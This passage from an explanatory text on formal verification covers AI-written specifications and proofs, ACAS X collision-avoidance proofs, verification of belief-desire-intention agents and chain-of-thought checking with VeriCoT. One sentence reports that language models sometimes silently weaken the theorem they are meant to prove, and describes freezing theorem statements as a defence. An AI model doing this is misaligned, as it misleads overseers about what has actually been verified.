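An AI model can also check a specification by trying to prove it false. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a dataset built around this idea. One AI agent writes solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, and the tool Aeneas translates them into Lean. The translation keeps details such as the size limits on numbers, so it would expose the midpoint error above. The researchers kept a program only if it passed its tests and the Rust and Lean versions gave the same outputs. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 passed this stage.

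A second agent wrote 11,533 candidate specifications for these programs. The researchers asked it to make some true and others false, for instance by leaving out a necessary condition or setting a limit off by one. A proving agent then received each statement in a fixed form and tried to prove either the statement or its negation. It had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 sampled statements and proved 1,054, or 52.7%.

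The other 47.3% were not all bad specifications, since they include statements that the second agent had made false on purpose and statements that the prover couldn't settle in time. The 52.7% therefore depends on the prover's strength and the mix of statements, and doesn't measure how often AI-written specifications are wrong. CLEVER's references provide much better evidence of how often a specification is wrong.

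A refutation shows that the program and the specification disagree. If the program has passed its tests and the specification was supposed to be true, it makes sense to check the specification first. But this method can't detect a specification that is true but too weak to rule out wrong programs. "The output is in order" is true of every correct sorting program, so a prover would confirm it. Ganguly and colleagues filter out trivial and vacuous statements, but a statement can be hard to prove and still allow wrong programs.

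*Mutation testing* looks for weak specifications by damaging the program instead. If we change `x ≤ y` to `y ≤ x` in the sorting program above, it sorts from largest to smallest. A specification that only requires the output to contain the right number of copies of each value still holds for the damaged program, so it is too weak. AEGIS can produce such damaged programs, but Ganguly and colleagues haven't yet used them to evaluate specifications.

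### One author for the program and the specification

For small programs, writing the proof is no longer the main difficulty. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 423 Lean specifications, and it produced verified code for 95% of them with up to 50 model calls for each. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a job that had earlier taken three specialists five months.

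Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, since the checker will reject it. This is right about proofs, barring bugs in the checker's kernel. But the checker doesn't check whether the specification expresses the right requirement, and increasingly the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof.

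Suppose a golf club asks an AI model for a program that lists players from best to worst. The lowest score wins in golf, but the model writes a program that puts the highest score first. It makes the same mistake in the specification, then proves that the program meets the specification. The proof is valid, but the program lists the worst player first, so the club announces the wrong winner.

A correctness proof is worth having because it rules out slips in the code, such as a forgotten case or a number that overflows, but it can't rule out a misunderstanding that the program and the specification share. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar distinction when discussing an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise one of the company's programs and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but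 don't think it settles whether the code is correct.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes make their task easier by silently weakening the theorem they are supposed to prove. AEGIS prevents this by having a separate agent write each theorem statement and freezing it before the prover sees it. However, two agents based on the same model may still misread a request in the same way.

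When there is no written request, a model has to work out from the code what the code should do. In December 2026 Anthropic measured how well this works for *logic bugs*, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as conflicts with the implicit rules that govern a program. The test used 21 known bugs in four libraries. In one condition Claude Mythos 5 saw only the code, and in the other the researchers also gave it the rule that the code broke. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (2026) gives the results:

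| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from a language model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Part of the improvement must come from the hint, since a model given a rule that the code breaks also learns where to look. Still, a model that infers its specification from the code will probably miss many of the rules that matter. It may even mistake a bug for intended behaviour and prove that the program always behaves that way.

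The obvious remedy is for people to read the specifications. Readers of older projects such as seL4 could reasonably assume that nobody would spend 20 person-years on an empty theorem, and Keles points out that researchers also had their reputations to protect. That assumption fails when a model can produce a proof overnight. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that automating specifications with AI can create a false sense of security. But CLEVER found that careful reading has limits too.

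It helps to give people less to read. In Theorem's approach, described in *lf-lean*, people write one *specification generator* that produces the specification for every task of a certain kind. For example, when a model translates Rocq code into Lean, each translation should be equivalent to the original. People have to get this rule right only once, however many files the model translates. The no-crash theorems used much the same approach. It works when one rule covers many programs, but most programs also have requirements of their own, like the golf club's.

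People can test those requirements with examples, checking that a specification accepts the right output for a sample input and rejects several wrong ones. The club's secretary doesn't need to read Lean to say who should win when the scores are 70 and 75. But a few examples can miss as much as any other test, and generated tests missed most of the wrong references in CLEVER. Attempting the proofs seems to be a more thorough test, as it was for the definitions behind Candle.

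The strongest check is to prove theorems about the specification itself. For sorting, one can prove that each input has exactly one acceptable output, which rules out every program that produces anything else. Many other programs have more than one acceptable output. A compressor, for example, can shorten a file in several ways. For these, one can prove that the specification rejects particular bad programs, such as a compressor that returns its input unchanged. Someone has to think of the bad programs first, and using a model to search for programs that meet the specification without doing the intended job could help. A complete specification can still be wrong. "Highest score first" fully determines the order of any list of different scores, but it would rank golfers backwards because the lowest score wins, and someone who knows the game would still have to catch the error.

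## An aircraft collision-avoidance system compared with a proof

A collision-avoidance system has a simple purpose, to keep aircraft apart, but a theorem about whether it succeeds has to cover moving aircraft and pilots as well as software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system airliners carry now. When another aircraft comes too close, both systems instruct the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas ACAS X chooses its advice using a huge table of scores that a computer produced by optimisation.

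To build the table, the designers modelled an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action can lead to several next states, each with a given probability. They attached a large penalty to a near collision. They also attached a small one to an alert, because pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them. The computer then worked out the expected score of every instruction, or *advisory*, at each point on a grid of states. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the best score.

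A table can be optimal in this sense and still allow collisions. If the scoring deducted 10,000 points for a near collision and 1 for an alert, the best policy would be to withhold an alert whenever it would reduce the chance of a near collision by less than 1 in 10,000.

Before the proof work, the main evidence that ACAS X was safe came from large numbers of simulated encounters, some based on recorded flights. These were realistic, but engineers could simulate only finitely many. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou went further in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) by calculating the probability of various undesirable events within a decision process like the designers'. Their results therefore depended on many of the same assumptions as the table.

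### Where an advisory is safe

The table's core has more than 29 million interpolation regions, too many for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead used the physics of flight to derive the conditions under which each advisory is safe, proved those conditions correct, and then compared them with the table.

The proof uses the developers' definition of a near collision: two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This puts a forbidden zone shaped like a hockey puck around the pilot's own aircraft.

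In the simplest model the aircraft fly head-on. Let r be the horizontal distance between them, c their closing speed, h the height of the other aircraft (the *intruder*) above the pilot's own, and v the pilot's vertical speed relative to the intruder. The motion follows three differential equations:

r′ = −c,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a.

The pilot chooses the acceleration a, within the limits set by the advisory. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the pilot must accelerate upwards at g/4 or more, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until reaching the target speed w. The slowest climb that complies gains a height of

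H(t) = vt + (g/8)t² until the aircraft reaches speed w,
H(t) = wt − 2(w − v)²/g after that.

Every other way of complying keeps the aircraft on or above this path. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every time t ≥ 0,

|r − ct| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100.

The intruder must always be outside the puck's width or below its underside. If the aircraft is descending when the advisory comes, the edge of the safe region follows the bottom of the puck, curving down and then up. It ends in a straight line at the target rate of climb. An intruder above the path can't be considered safe, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum.

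Suppose that both aircraft are flying level at the same height, 6,000 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. The pilot receives the climb advisory and responds at once. The aircraft reaches the target climb speed of 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. After 6.9 seconds the two aircraft are 500 feet apart horizontally, and even at the slowest permitted climb the aircraft has gained 133 feet. This is more than the required 100 feet, so the advisory is safe. If they had started 4,500 feet apart, the aircraft would have gained only 86 feet by the time they were 500 feet apart horizontally, and the advisory would not have been safe.

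Encounters at an angle reduce to the head-on case when neither aircraft turns. If the intruder's path relative to the pilot's aircraft passes 300 feet to one side of it, the 500 feet in the calculation becomes 400, by Pythagoras' theorem, and the rest stays the same.

### The proof

Jeannin and colleagues wrote the model in *differential dynamic logic*, a language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In simplified form, their first theorem is

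```
safe →
[ ( (keep the advisory  ∪  (pick a new advisory; ?safe));
    pilot picks an acceleration a;
    {r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  pilot follows the advisory}
  )* ]  no near collision
```

The ∪ means a free choice, and `?safe` lets a run continue only if the new advisory meets the condition above. The star means the whole sequence can repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the theorem covers infinitely many flights of any length.

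The proof is by induction on the number of repetitions, much like the soundness proof for a small logic. The condition holds at the start. It still holds after any stretch of flight under the same advisory, because it already covered all later times. If the system picks a new advisory, the test ensures that the condition holds for that one too. At t = 0, the condition rules out a near collision at that moment.

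The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the argument, using Mathematica for some of the algebra, so both are part of the trusted base. The condition is slow to evaluate because it refers to every future time. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote an equivalent formula that uses only the current positions and speeds, and proved the equivalence in KeYmaera X. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this step as an example of how to carry a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

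A second theorem allows for the pilot's reaction time. In the illustration, if the pilot flies level for three seconds before responding, the aircraft has climbed only 58 feet when the intruder comes within 500 feet, so starting 6,000 feet apart is no longer safe. The theorem also has to cover pilots who do the wrong thing during the delay. If they can accelerate downwards at up to g/3 for those three seconds, the aircraft must start about 14,150 feet apart.

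### Billions of disagreements

The team first tried the method on run 12, an early version of the table, and reported the results in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* (2015). In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues then checked every grid point of the next version, run 13. They counted a disagreement only where the table's advisory failed the condition and some other advisory passed it.

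| Comparison | States examined | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on encounters, immediate response | 4,461,600 | 32,782 |
| Run 13, immediate response | 648,591,384,375 | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |
| Run 13, response after 3 seconds | 648,591,384,375 | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) |

The remaining 97.7% in the last row includes states in which no advisory passed, so it is not the share of safe advice. There were 11,524 such states in the run 12 comparison. The 2.3% may also be too low. The 2016 paper reports about 15 billion disagreements for the same kind of check, but only about 196 billion states examined, which would make the share nearly 8%.

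Some of the disagreements were serious. In one, the aircraft were 4,000 feet apart and closing slowly, at 180 feet per second. The pilot was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher, was descending at the same rate. Had both continued, they would have passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would have levelled off where the intruder was heading and passed within 67 feet of it vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of how long the aircraft would take to meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

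In other cases the advisory was useless, because it ruled out vertical speeds that would have avoided the intruder and allowed some that would not. The table also sometimes gave no advisory when one was needed. In one such case, an intruder 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally was descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot had started climbing during the next second, even the strongest descent available after that would have come too late.

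The developers objected that many of the disagreements were false alarms. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, or none, and strengthens or reverses it if the danger grows, but the first theorems required every advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. In response, Jeannin and colleagues introduced a weaker condition, *safeable*, which an advisory meets if a later one can still correct it.

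They checked all 648 billion states again under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took a computer cluster about eight days. Disagreements fell to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on the combination. In one disagreement, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and coming down faster. The advisory was to keep descending. Even the strongest follow-up, a descent at 2,500 feet per minute, could not get the pilot's aircraft out of the way, though a climb would have.

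The theorem behind the safeable condition has a gap that the first theorem doesn't. In its model, the system must choose a new safeable advisory when the old one expires. If there were none, the run would end, and the theorem would not cover what the aircraft did next. Jeannin and colleagues thought a safeable advisory would always be available but had not proved it.

Jeannin and colleagues turned many of the disagreements into simulated encounters for stress-testing the full system, and shared such encounters with the developers. The full system resolved many of the encounters that had failed only the stricter condition. The developers' own simulations had also independently found some of the problems, including a "do not climb" fault much like the one above, but the proof showed where to look among hundreds of billions of states. Meeting the conditions is sufficient for safety in the model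 but not always necessary, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the advice was dangerous.

### Between the grid points

The comparison was exhaustive only for the grid points, and real aircraft are nearly always somewhere between them. Interpolation can produce an advisory there that is not the best at any neighbouring point. For example, suppose that three advisories have these scores:

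| Advisory | First grid point | Second grid point | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Descend | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Do not climb | 6 | 6 | **6** |

Checking the two grid points would cover "climb" and "descend" but miss "do not climb", which the pilot would hear halfway between them. The safety theorems apply at every position, so one could in principle check whole regions, but Jeannin and colleagues left that for later. They also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes to its scores in flight, for instance when the ground is near.

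### Assumptions that a monitor can check

Even where the table agrees with the theorems, the result depends on how the aircraft and pilots behave.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The pilot starts to comply within a set delay, 3 or 5 seconds depending on the advisory in the developers' model. | The pilot is distracted or obeys air traffic control instead. |
| The pilot then accelerates at g/4 or more, or g/3 for strengthened advisories. | The pilot responds too gently. |
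| The intruder keeps a constant speed and direction. | It turns or levels off, or its own collision-avoidance system makes it manoeuvre. |
| The pilot's aircraft does not turn. | It is following a curved approach to an airport. |
| ACAS X knows all positions and speeds exactly. | A sensor gives a wrong altitude. |

A *runtime monitor* can check some of these assumptions during the flight. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the monitor from the verified model. The monitor is a formula that compares the old values of the variables with the new ones and is true only if the model allows the change (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*).

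One such formula checks the advisory. In the 6,000-foot illustration, it would allow "climb" only if the intruder was less than 33 feet above the pilot's aircraft. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues were discussing with the developers whether to use this check as a monitor, along with two ways of building the safe regions into the scores. With a monitor, ACAS X would replace any final advisory that failed the check with a safe one, if one existed. The monitor would also cover positions between the grid points and any later version of the table. Under the stricter condition, however, it would also override the mild first advisories that the developers wanted to keep.

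Another formula can check whether the aircraft are moving as the model predicts. If an intruder has been descending at 25 feet per second, the model predicts that it will be 25 feet lower one second later. If it is only 10 feet lower, it has begun to level off, and the proof no longer covers the encounter. A similar check can catch a pilot who has not begun to climb in time. But the monitor can detect these failures only after they happen, when there may be no safe advisory left. It also relies on the same sensors as ACAS X, so it would miss an altitude reading that was always 200 feet too high.

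*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes one of the assumptions instead of monitoring it. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions, and a safe strategy for the pilot has to work against every intruder move the model allows.

### Neural networks in place of the table

The tables take up a lot of memory, which is scarce in an aircraft's computer. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a neural network trained to imitate a table needs about a thousandth of the storage and performs about as well in simulation. But a network's output between the tested points is hard to predict. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) therefore calculated every way an encounter could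 unfold, given limits on how the aircraft could move. They proved that some networks inspired by ACAS X were safe within those limits. With looser limits, the same analysis found potentially unsafe encounters.

Many other researchers had verified properties of a network's individual answers, such as which turn it advises in a certain range of positions. Verifying single answers doesn't show whether a series of them keeps two aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They studied a network version of an early ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft, and found encounters that ended in collisions.

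Teuber and colleagues connected such networks to the earlier proof. They tried to prove that a network satisfies the formula ModelPlex derives for checking advisories, for every input in the safe region. If it does, the safety theorem also applies to the network, for flights of any length. They succeeded for some scenarios in a standard test problem based on the vertical version of ACAS X, and for others they mapped all the regions where the network's advice was unsafe. Unlike the comparison with the table, this check leaves no gaps between grid points. It still depends on the theorem's assumptions about pilots, intruders and sensors.

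### ACAS X in 2026

In 2015 ACAS X was due to enter service around 2020. The FAA has approved the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, since 2020 but has yet to certify a commercial product, The Air Current reports. European regulators have approved ACAS Xa too, but no airline flies with it, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it hopes to certify ACAS Xu in 2027 and the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, around 2029. ACSS doesn't expect ACAS Xa to be in use before 2035 without a new law.

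A new law became more likely after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, has called on the FAA to require ACAS X on all new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS. The NTSB bases its case for the helicopter version on simulation, in which a prototype more than halved the risk of a near collision, according to an NTSB presentation (2026).

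Even if the airliner had carried ACAS Xa, the system would not have issued an instruction to climb or descend. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that both ACAS Xa and TCAS withhold such instructions at low altitude, where the collision happened. Checking the score table alone could not have revealed this, however many states the check covered.

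## Agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals

For some agents, programmers write out in readable form what the agent believes, what it is supposed to achieve and when it may take each action. A theorem can therefore cover the agent's reasoning as well as its movements. ACAS X, by contrast, picks its advice by comparing scores in a table that contains no reasons a person could examine.

Most of these agents follow the *belief–desire–intention* model, which is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. A belief here is a formula stored in the agent's memory, and the term does not imply that the agent has a mind. Beliefs can be incomplete or wrong, as *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) notes. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

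### An agent that fetches a block

Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen (2021), in *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming*, proposed verifying such agents in the proof assistant Isabelle. Tests can cover only a few of the paths an agent might take, but agent programs are short and written in high-level terms, which should make them easier to reason about. They chose the agent language GOAL and began with about 400 lines of Isabelle. A year later Jensen (2022), in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, completed the framework and applied it to an agent that has to fetch a block from another room and bring it to a "dropzone". The agent starts in this mental state:

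```
beliefs:  in-dropzone, ¬in-room, ¬holding, ¬at-block
goals:    collect
```

In a GOAL mental state, the beliefs must not contradict one another, no goal may already follow from the beliefs, and no goal may be a contradiction.

The agent's rules refer to its mental state through two operators. B φ is true if the agent's beliefs imply φ. G φ is true if a single goal implies φ and the beliefs don't. An agent whose goal is "be at home and watch a movie" therefore also has the goal "be at home". Jensen (2021) points out in *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* that an agent with "be at home" and "watch a movie" as separate goals doesn't have the goal of doing both at once.

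The block agent has five actions:

| Action | Condition | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| go-room | B in-dropzone ∧ ¬B holding | in-room |
| go-block | B in-room ∧ ¬B at-block ∧ ¬B holding | at-block |
| pick-up | B at-block ∧ ¬B holding | holding |
| go-dropzone | B in-room ∧ B holding | in-dropzone |
| put-down | B in-dropzone ∧ B holding | collect |

The condition ¬B holding means that the agent has no belief that it is holding a block. This is weaker than believing that it isn't holding one.

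### Proving what an action does

The proofs use *Hoare triples*, which are statements of the form {φ} a {ψ}: if φ holds before action a, then ψ holds after it. The triple for picking up the block is

{B at-block ∧ ¬B holding} pick-up {B holding}.

Other triples, called frame axioms, describe what an action leaves unchanged. If an action's condition isn't met, the mental state stays the same.

A proof system derives further triples from these. For example, to show that the rule "if χ, do a" leads from φ to ψ, one has to prove {φ ∧ χ} a {ψ} and that φ ∧ ¬χ implies ψ. The second condition is needed because the agent does nothing when χ is false, so ψ must already be true.

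Jensen's main theorem is that this proof system is sound, so every triple it derives is true of the agent. As with the calculus of three rules, the proof is by induction on the rules, and Isabelle checked it. The delicate case is the rule that lets a proof start from the programmer's own triples, because these might contradict each other. Suppose that a careless programmer adds the frame axiom {¬B holding} pick-up {¬B holding}. Together with the triple above, it gives

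{B at-block ∧ ¬B holding} pick-up {B holding ∧ ¬B holding}.

The system could use this contradiction to prove that picking up the block makes the agent believe anything at all. To prevent this, the framework requires the agent's developer to prove, before using the programmer's triples, that at least one way of updating the beliefs satisfies them all.

### From triples to a finished task

The property that Jensen proved about the block agent is

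B in-dropzone ∧ ¬B at-block ∧ ¬B holding ∧ G collect ↦ B collect.

The arrow ↦ ("leads to") means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is true then or later. The proof has five steps, one for each action. In the third step, φ is the state in which the agent is standing next to the block, and ψ is the state in which it believes that it is holding the block and still has the goal of collecting it.

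1. None of the five actions can take the agent from φ to anything except φ or ψ. The conditions of the other four are false in φ, so those actions change nothing.
2. One action, pick-up, always leads from φ to ψ.
3. Every action gets its turn again and again. Jensen assumes this about the way the agent schedules its actions.

The agent therefore stays in φ until pick-up is scheduled, and then reaches ψ. The other steps work the same way, and chaining all the steps gives the theorem.

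The framework takes up about 2,400 lines of Isabelle, and the example another 1,100, even though the example's agent never has more than one useful action to choose from. The framework handles only one agent at a time. It also handles only propositional logic, so it can't express a statement such as "every block is in some room" without listing the blocks and rooms. Jensen describes the proofs as tedious and thinks they need more automation.

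The theorem also proves only that the agent *believes* it has collected the block. Jensen assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state, so if the block slips out of the gripper on the way back, the agent still believes it is holding the block. The theorem still holds when the agent then goes to the dropzone, opens an empty gripper and believes that it has finished.

### Trying every input

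The most developed alternative is *model checking*, in which a program explores every possible run of a system and looks for one that violates a given property. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies it to agents written in a language called Gwendolen. The model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's program on a modified Java virtual machine. Whenever the agent reads its sensors, AJPF branches and tries each combination of inputs that the researchers have allowed. If a run violates the property, AJPF reports that run.

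They argue that the most important thing to verify is that the agent "*never* deliberately makes a choice it *believes* to be unsafe". One of their examples is a cruise controller for a car. AJPF verified that

□(A accelerate → B safe),

which means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The agent receives four yes-or-no inputs, including whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. AJPF even tried the combination in which the driver does both.

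The same study reports the resources needed to check a satellite controller. The satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster breaks. The researchers had already tested the program in simulation and on laboratory hardware.

| Thrusters that may break | Property, assuming the satellite receives a flight plan | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | If the plan works, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. | 33 | 10 seconds |
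| x only | The same, if the plan works and the thruster can be repaired. | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| x, y and z | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

Dennis and colleagues wanted to check the second property with all three thrusters liable to break, but the model became too large. They call the tool very slow, but it was still worth running because it exposed cases that testing had missed, such as a thruster breaking again after the agent had repaired it. The researchers added rules to handle these cases.

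To limit the number of cases, they treated the agent's reasoning as instantaneous, so its inputs could change only when it acted. The check therefore does not cover faults that appear while a real satellite's computer is still computing its next action.

### Right choices from false beliefs

Suppose the cruise controller's distance sensor reads 60 metres when the true gap is 20. The agent believes it is safe, accelerates and hits the car in front, even though it has satisfied the verified property throughout.

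Other researchers had already used KeYmaera, a forerunner of the prover used for ACAS X, to prove that cars keeping a certain distance don't collide. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the agent keeps that distance as far as it knows. Together, these proofs rule out a collision only if the belief "safe" is true whenever the agent holds it, which Dennis and colleagues openly assume.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give two reasons for verifying choices instead of outcomes. The first is that nobody can build a perfect model of the world, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. This is true, but it applies equally to the proof about ACAS X, which was useful because it stated its assumptions about pilots and aircraft. An imperfect model is a reason to state the assumptions, and Dennis and colleagues do this themselves in another example,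 a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The researchers then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot is always right about which square it is in.
- The person doesn't move.

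From these, a separate logic tool proved that the robot will find the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could crawl into a square that the robot has already searched. The first reason supports verifying the robot's choices separately from its beliefs, but it doesn't justify verifying only the choices. If the robot's sensor misses one buried person in five, the robot will mark that person's square as empty and leave them behind, even though each of its choices was correct given its beliefs.

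Their second reason is that we judge people this way. We say someone acted safely if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. Arguments for certifying an aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, whereas an agent's choices can be checked. Checking also helps after an accident, because engineers who trust the check can look for the fault in the agent's beliefs instead of its rules.

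But we also hold people responsible for what they fail to find out. We blame a driver who changes lanes without looking, even if they sincerely believe the lane is clear. That driver would not violate Fisher and colleagues' general rule, which forbids an agent to intend to achieve something if it believes that achieving it will lead to a bad result. Ignorance makes this rule easier to satisfy, and an agent with no beliefs about consequences always satisfies it.

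The exact wording of a property determines which agents satisfy it. Dennis and colleagues' safety formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, but they paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad is happening. An agent with no beliefs satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula. Like the formula, the cruise controller's property requires a positive belief, since the agent may not accelerate unless it believes that it is safe. One of Fisher and colleagues' properties for an unmanned aircraft is looser. It requires that if the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes that its direction is to the right, so a program that recorded "turning right" but flew straight on would satisfy it.

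Fisher and colleagues say that the accuracy of an agent's beliefs needs a separate analysis, which they leave to other methods. Sensors are never perfect, so that analysis will probably have to use probabilities. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, describe how to export AJPF's models to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

### What vouches for each tool

Isabelle's kernel checked every step of the proof about the block agent, but AJPF has no such kernel. When AJPF finds no violation, the user has to trust the model checker, the modified virtual machine and the Gwendolen interpreter, and nobody has proved these correct. A bug that made AJPF skip a branch could hide a dangerous run. A reported violation is more reliable than a finding of no violation, because it comes with a run that engineers can inspect.

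AJPF has the advantage of checking the program that the agent will run, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it partly for this reason. Jensen's theorem is about a logical description of the agent, which he based on a real GOAL program but simplified considerably. Isabelle didn't check the translation, so the block agent's property is known to hold for the description but not for the program. The cruise controller's property is believed to hold for the program itself, because unverified software checked it by exhaustive search.

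### Larger languages and a rover's battery

The agents formalised in proof assistants are still simple. Xu, Rivière and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B*, point out that neither Jensen's work nor a 2024 project by Wright, Dennis and others allows a plan to contain subgoals. They have used the modelling language Event-B to encode CAN, a richer agent language with subgoals, parallel tasks and goals that the agent retries after a failure. So far they have formalised CAN's syntax, but not the full process of selecting and carrying out plans. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, consider systems with more than one agent.

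Xu and colleagues' example is a rover that travels between waypoints and can stop to recharge. Each move lowers its battery from high to low, or from low to empty. They wanted to prove that the battery never runs out, but the property was false because the rover's rule allowed it to move whenever the battery wasn't empty, even on low power. When they changed the rule to allow movement only on high power, the proof succeeded.

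The proof shows only that "power is empty" never appears among the rover's beliefs. In the model, those beliefs change only through the rover's own actions, and each move uses one level of charge. If cold weather drained the real battery twice as fast, the rover could stop between waypoints while still believing that its power was low.

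## Language-model agents and their chains of reasoning

The block agent's five actions fit in a small table, so Jensen could prove theorems about them. Many newer agents have no such table. Their decisions come from a *language model*, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word. A program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the text contains a command, such as one to edit a file, the program carries it out.

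Nobody has proved that a large language model reasons correctly. The network's size is one obstacle, but a more basic one is that nobody knows how to state the theorem. Sorting has a one-line specification, and the networks that imitate ACAS X must stay within a safe region. But a language model answers questions about tax law, medicine and software, so a specification requiring correct answers would have to define correctness in all these fields.

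A narrower theorem, that the model never writes an invalid step, would probably be false. The network gives practically every word some probability, so if the program picks words at random according to these probabilities, any sentence can follow any other. Always picking the most likely word removes the randomness but doesn't guarantee that the next step is valid. A derivation in the calculus of three rules can't contain a line that breaks the rules, but a model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, is ordinary prose, where "therefore" can introduce a conclusion that doesn't follow.

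People can still check what a model wrote on a particular occasion, and how the surrounding program connects one answer to the next.

### Translating each step into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a system that checks a chain of thought one step at a time. It uses a language model as translator and Z3, an automatic solver, as checker. Each step goes through the same procedure:

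1. The language model translates the step into a formula, adding new vocabulary if necessary. If it still has no usable formula after several attempts, the step is *untranslatable*.
2. If the formulas accepted so far contradict the new one, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. If the accepted formulas imply the new one, VeriCoT accepts the step.
4. Otherwise, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, in a source document or in common sense. VeriCoT drops any premise that conflicts with what it has already accepted. If the step now follows, VeriCoT accepts it along with the premises. If not, the step is *ungrounded*.

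A chain passes if VeriCoT accepts every step. In Feng and colleagues' example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023, and a document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

| Step | Formula | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the question |
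| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | common sense: nobody's age exceeds the year minus their birth year |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x) | the document, whose rule goes up to 21 |
| Therefore Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(charlie) | the steps above |

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the second step had been "at most 15". But their premise only limits Charlie's age to 18 or less, which is consistent with "at most 15". The step would still fail, but as ungrounded. The error is harmless, though it shows that even experts can misjudge what a formula implies.

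### An invalid step that passes

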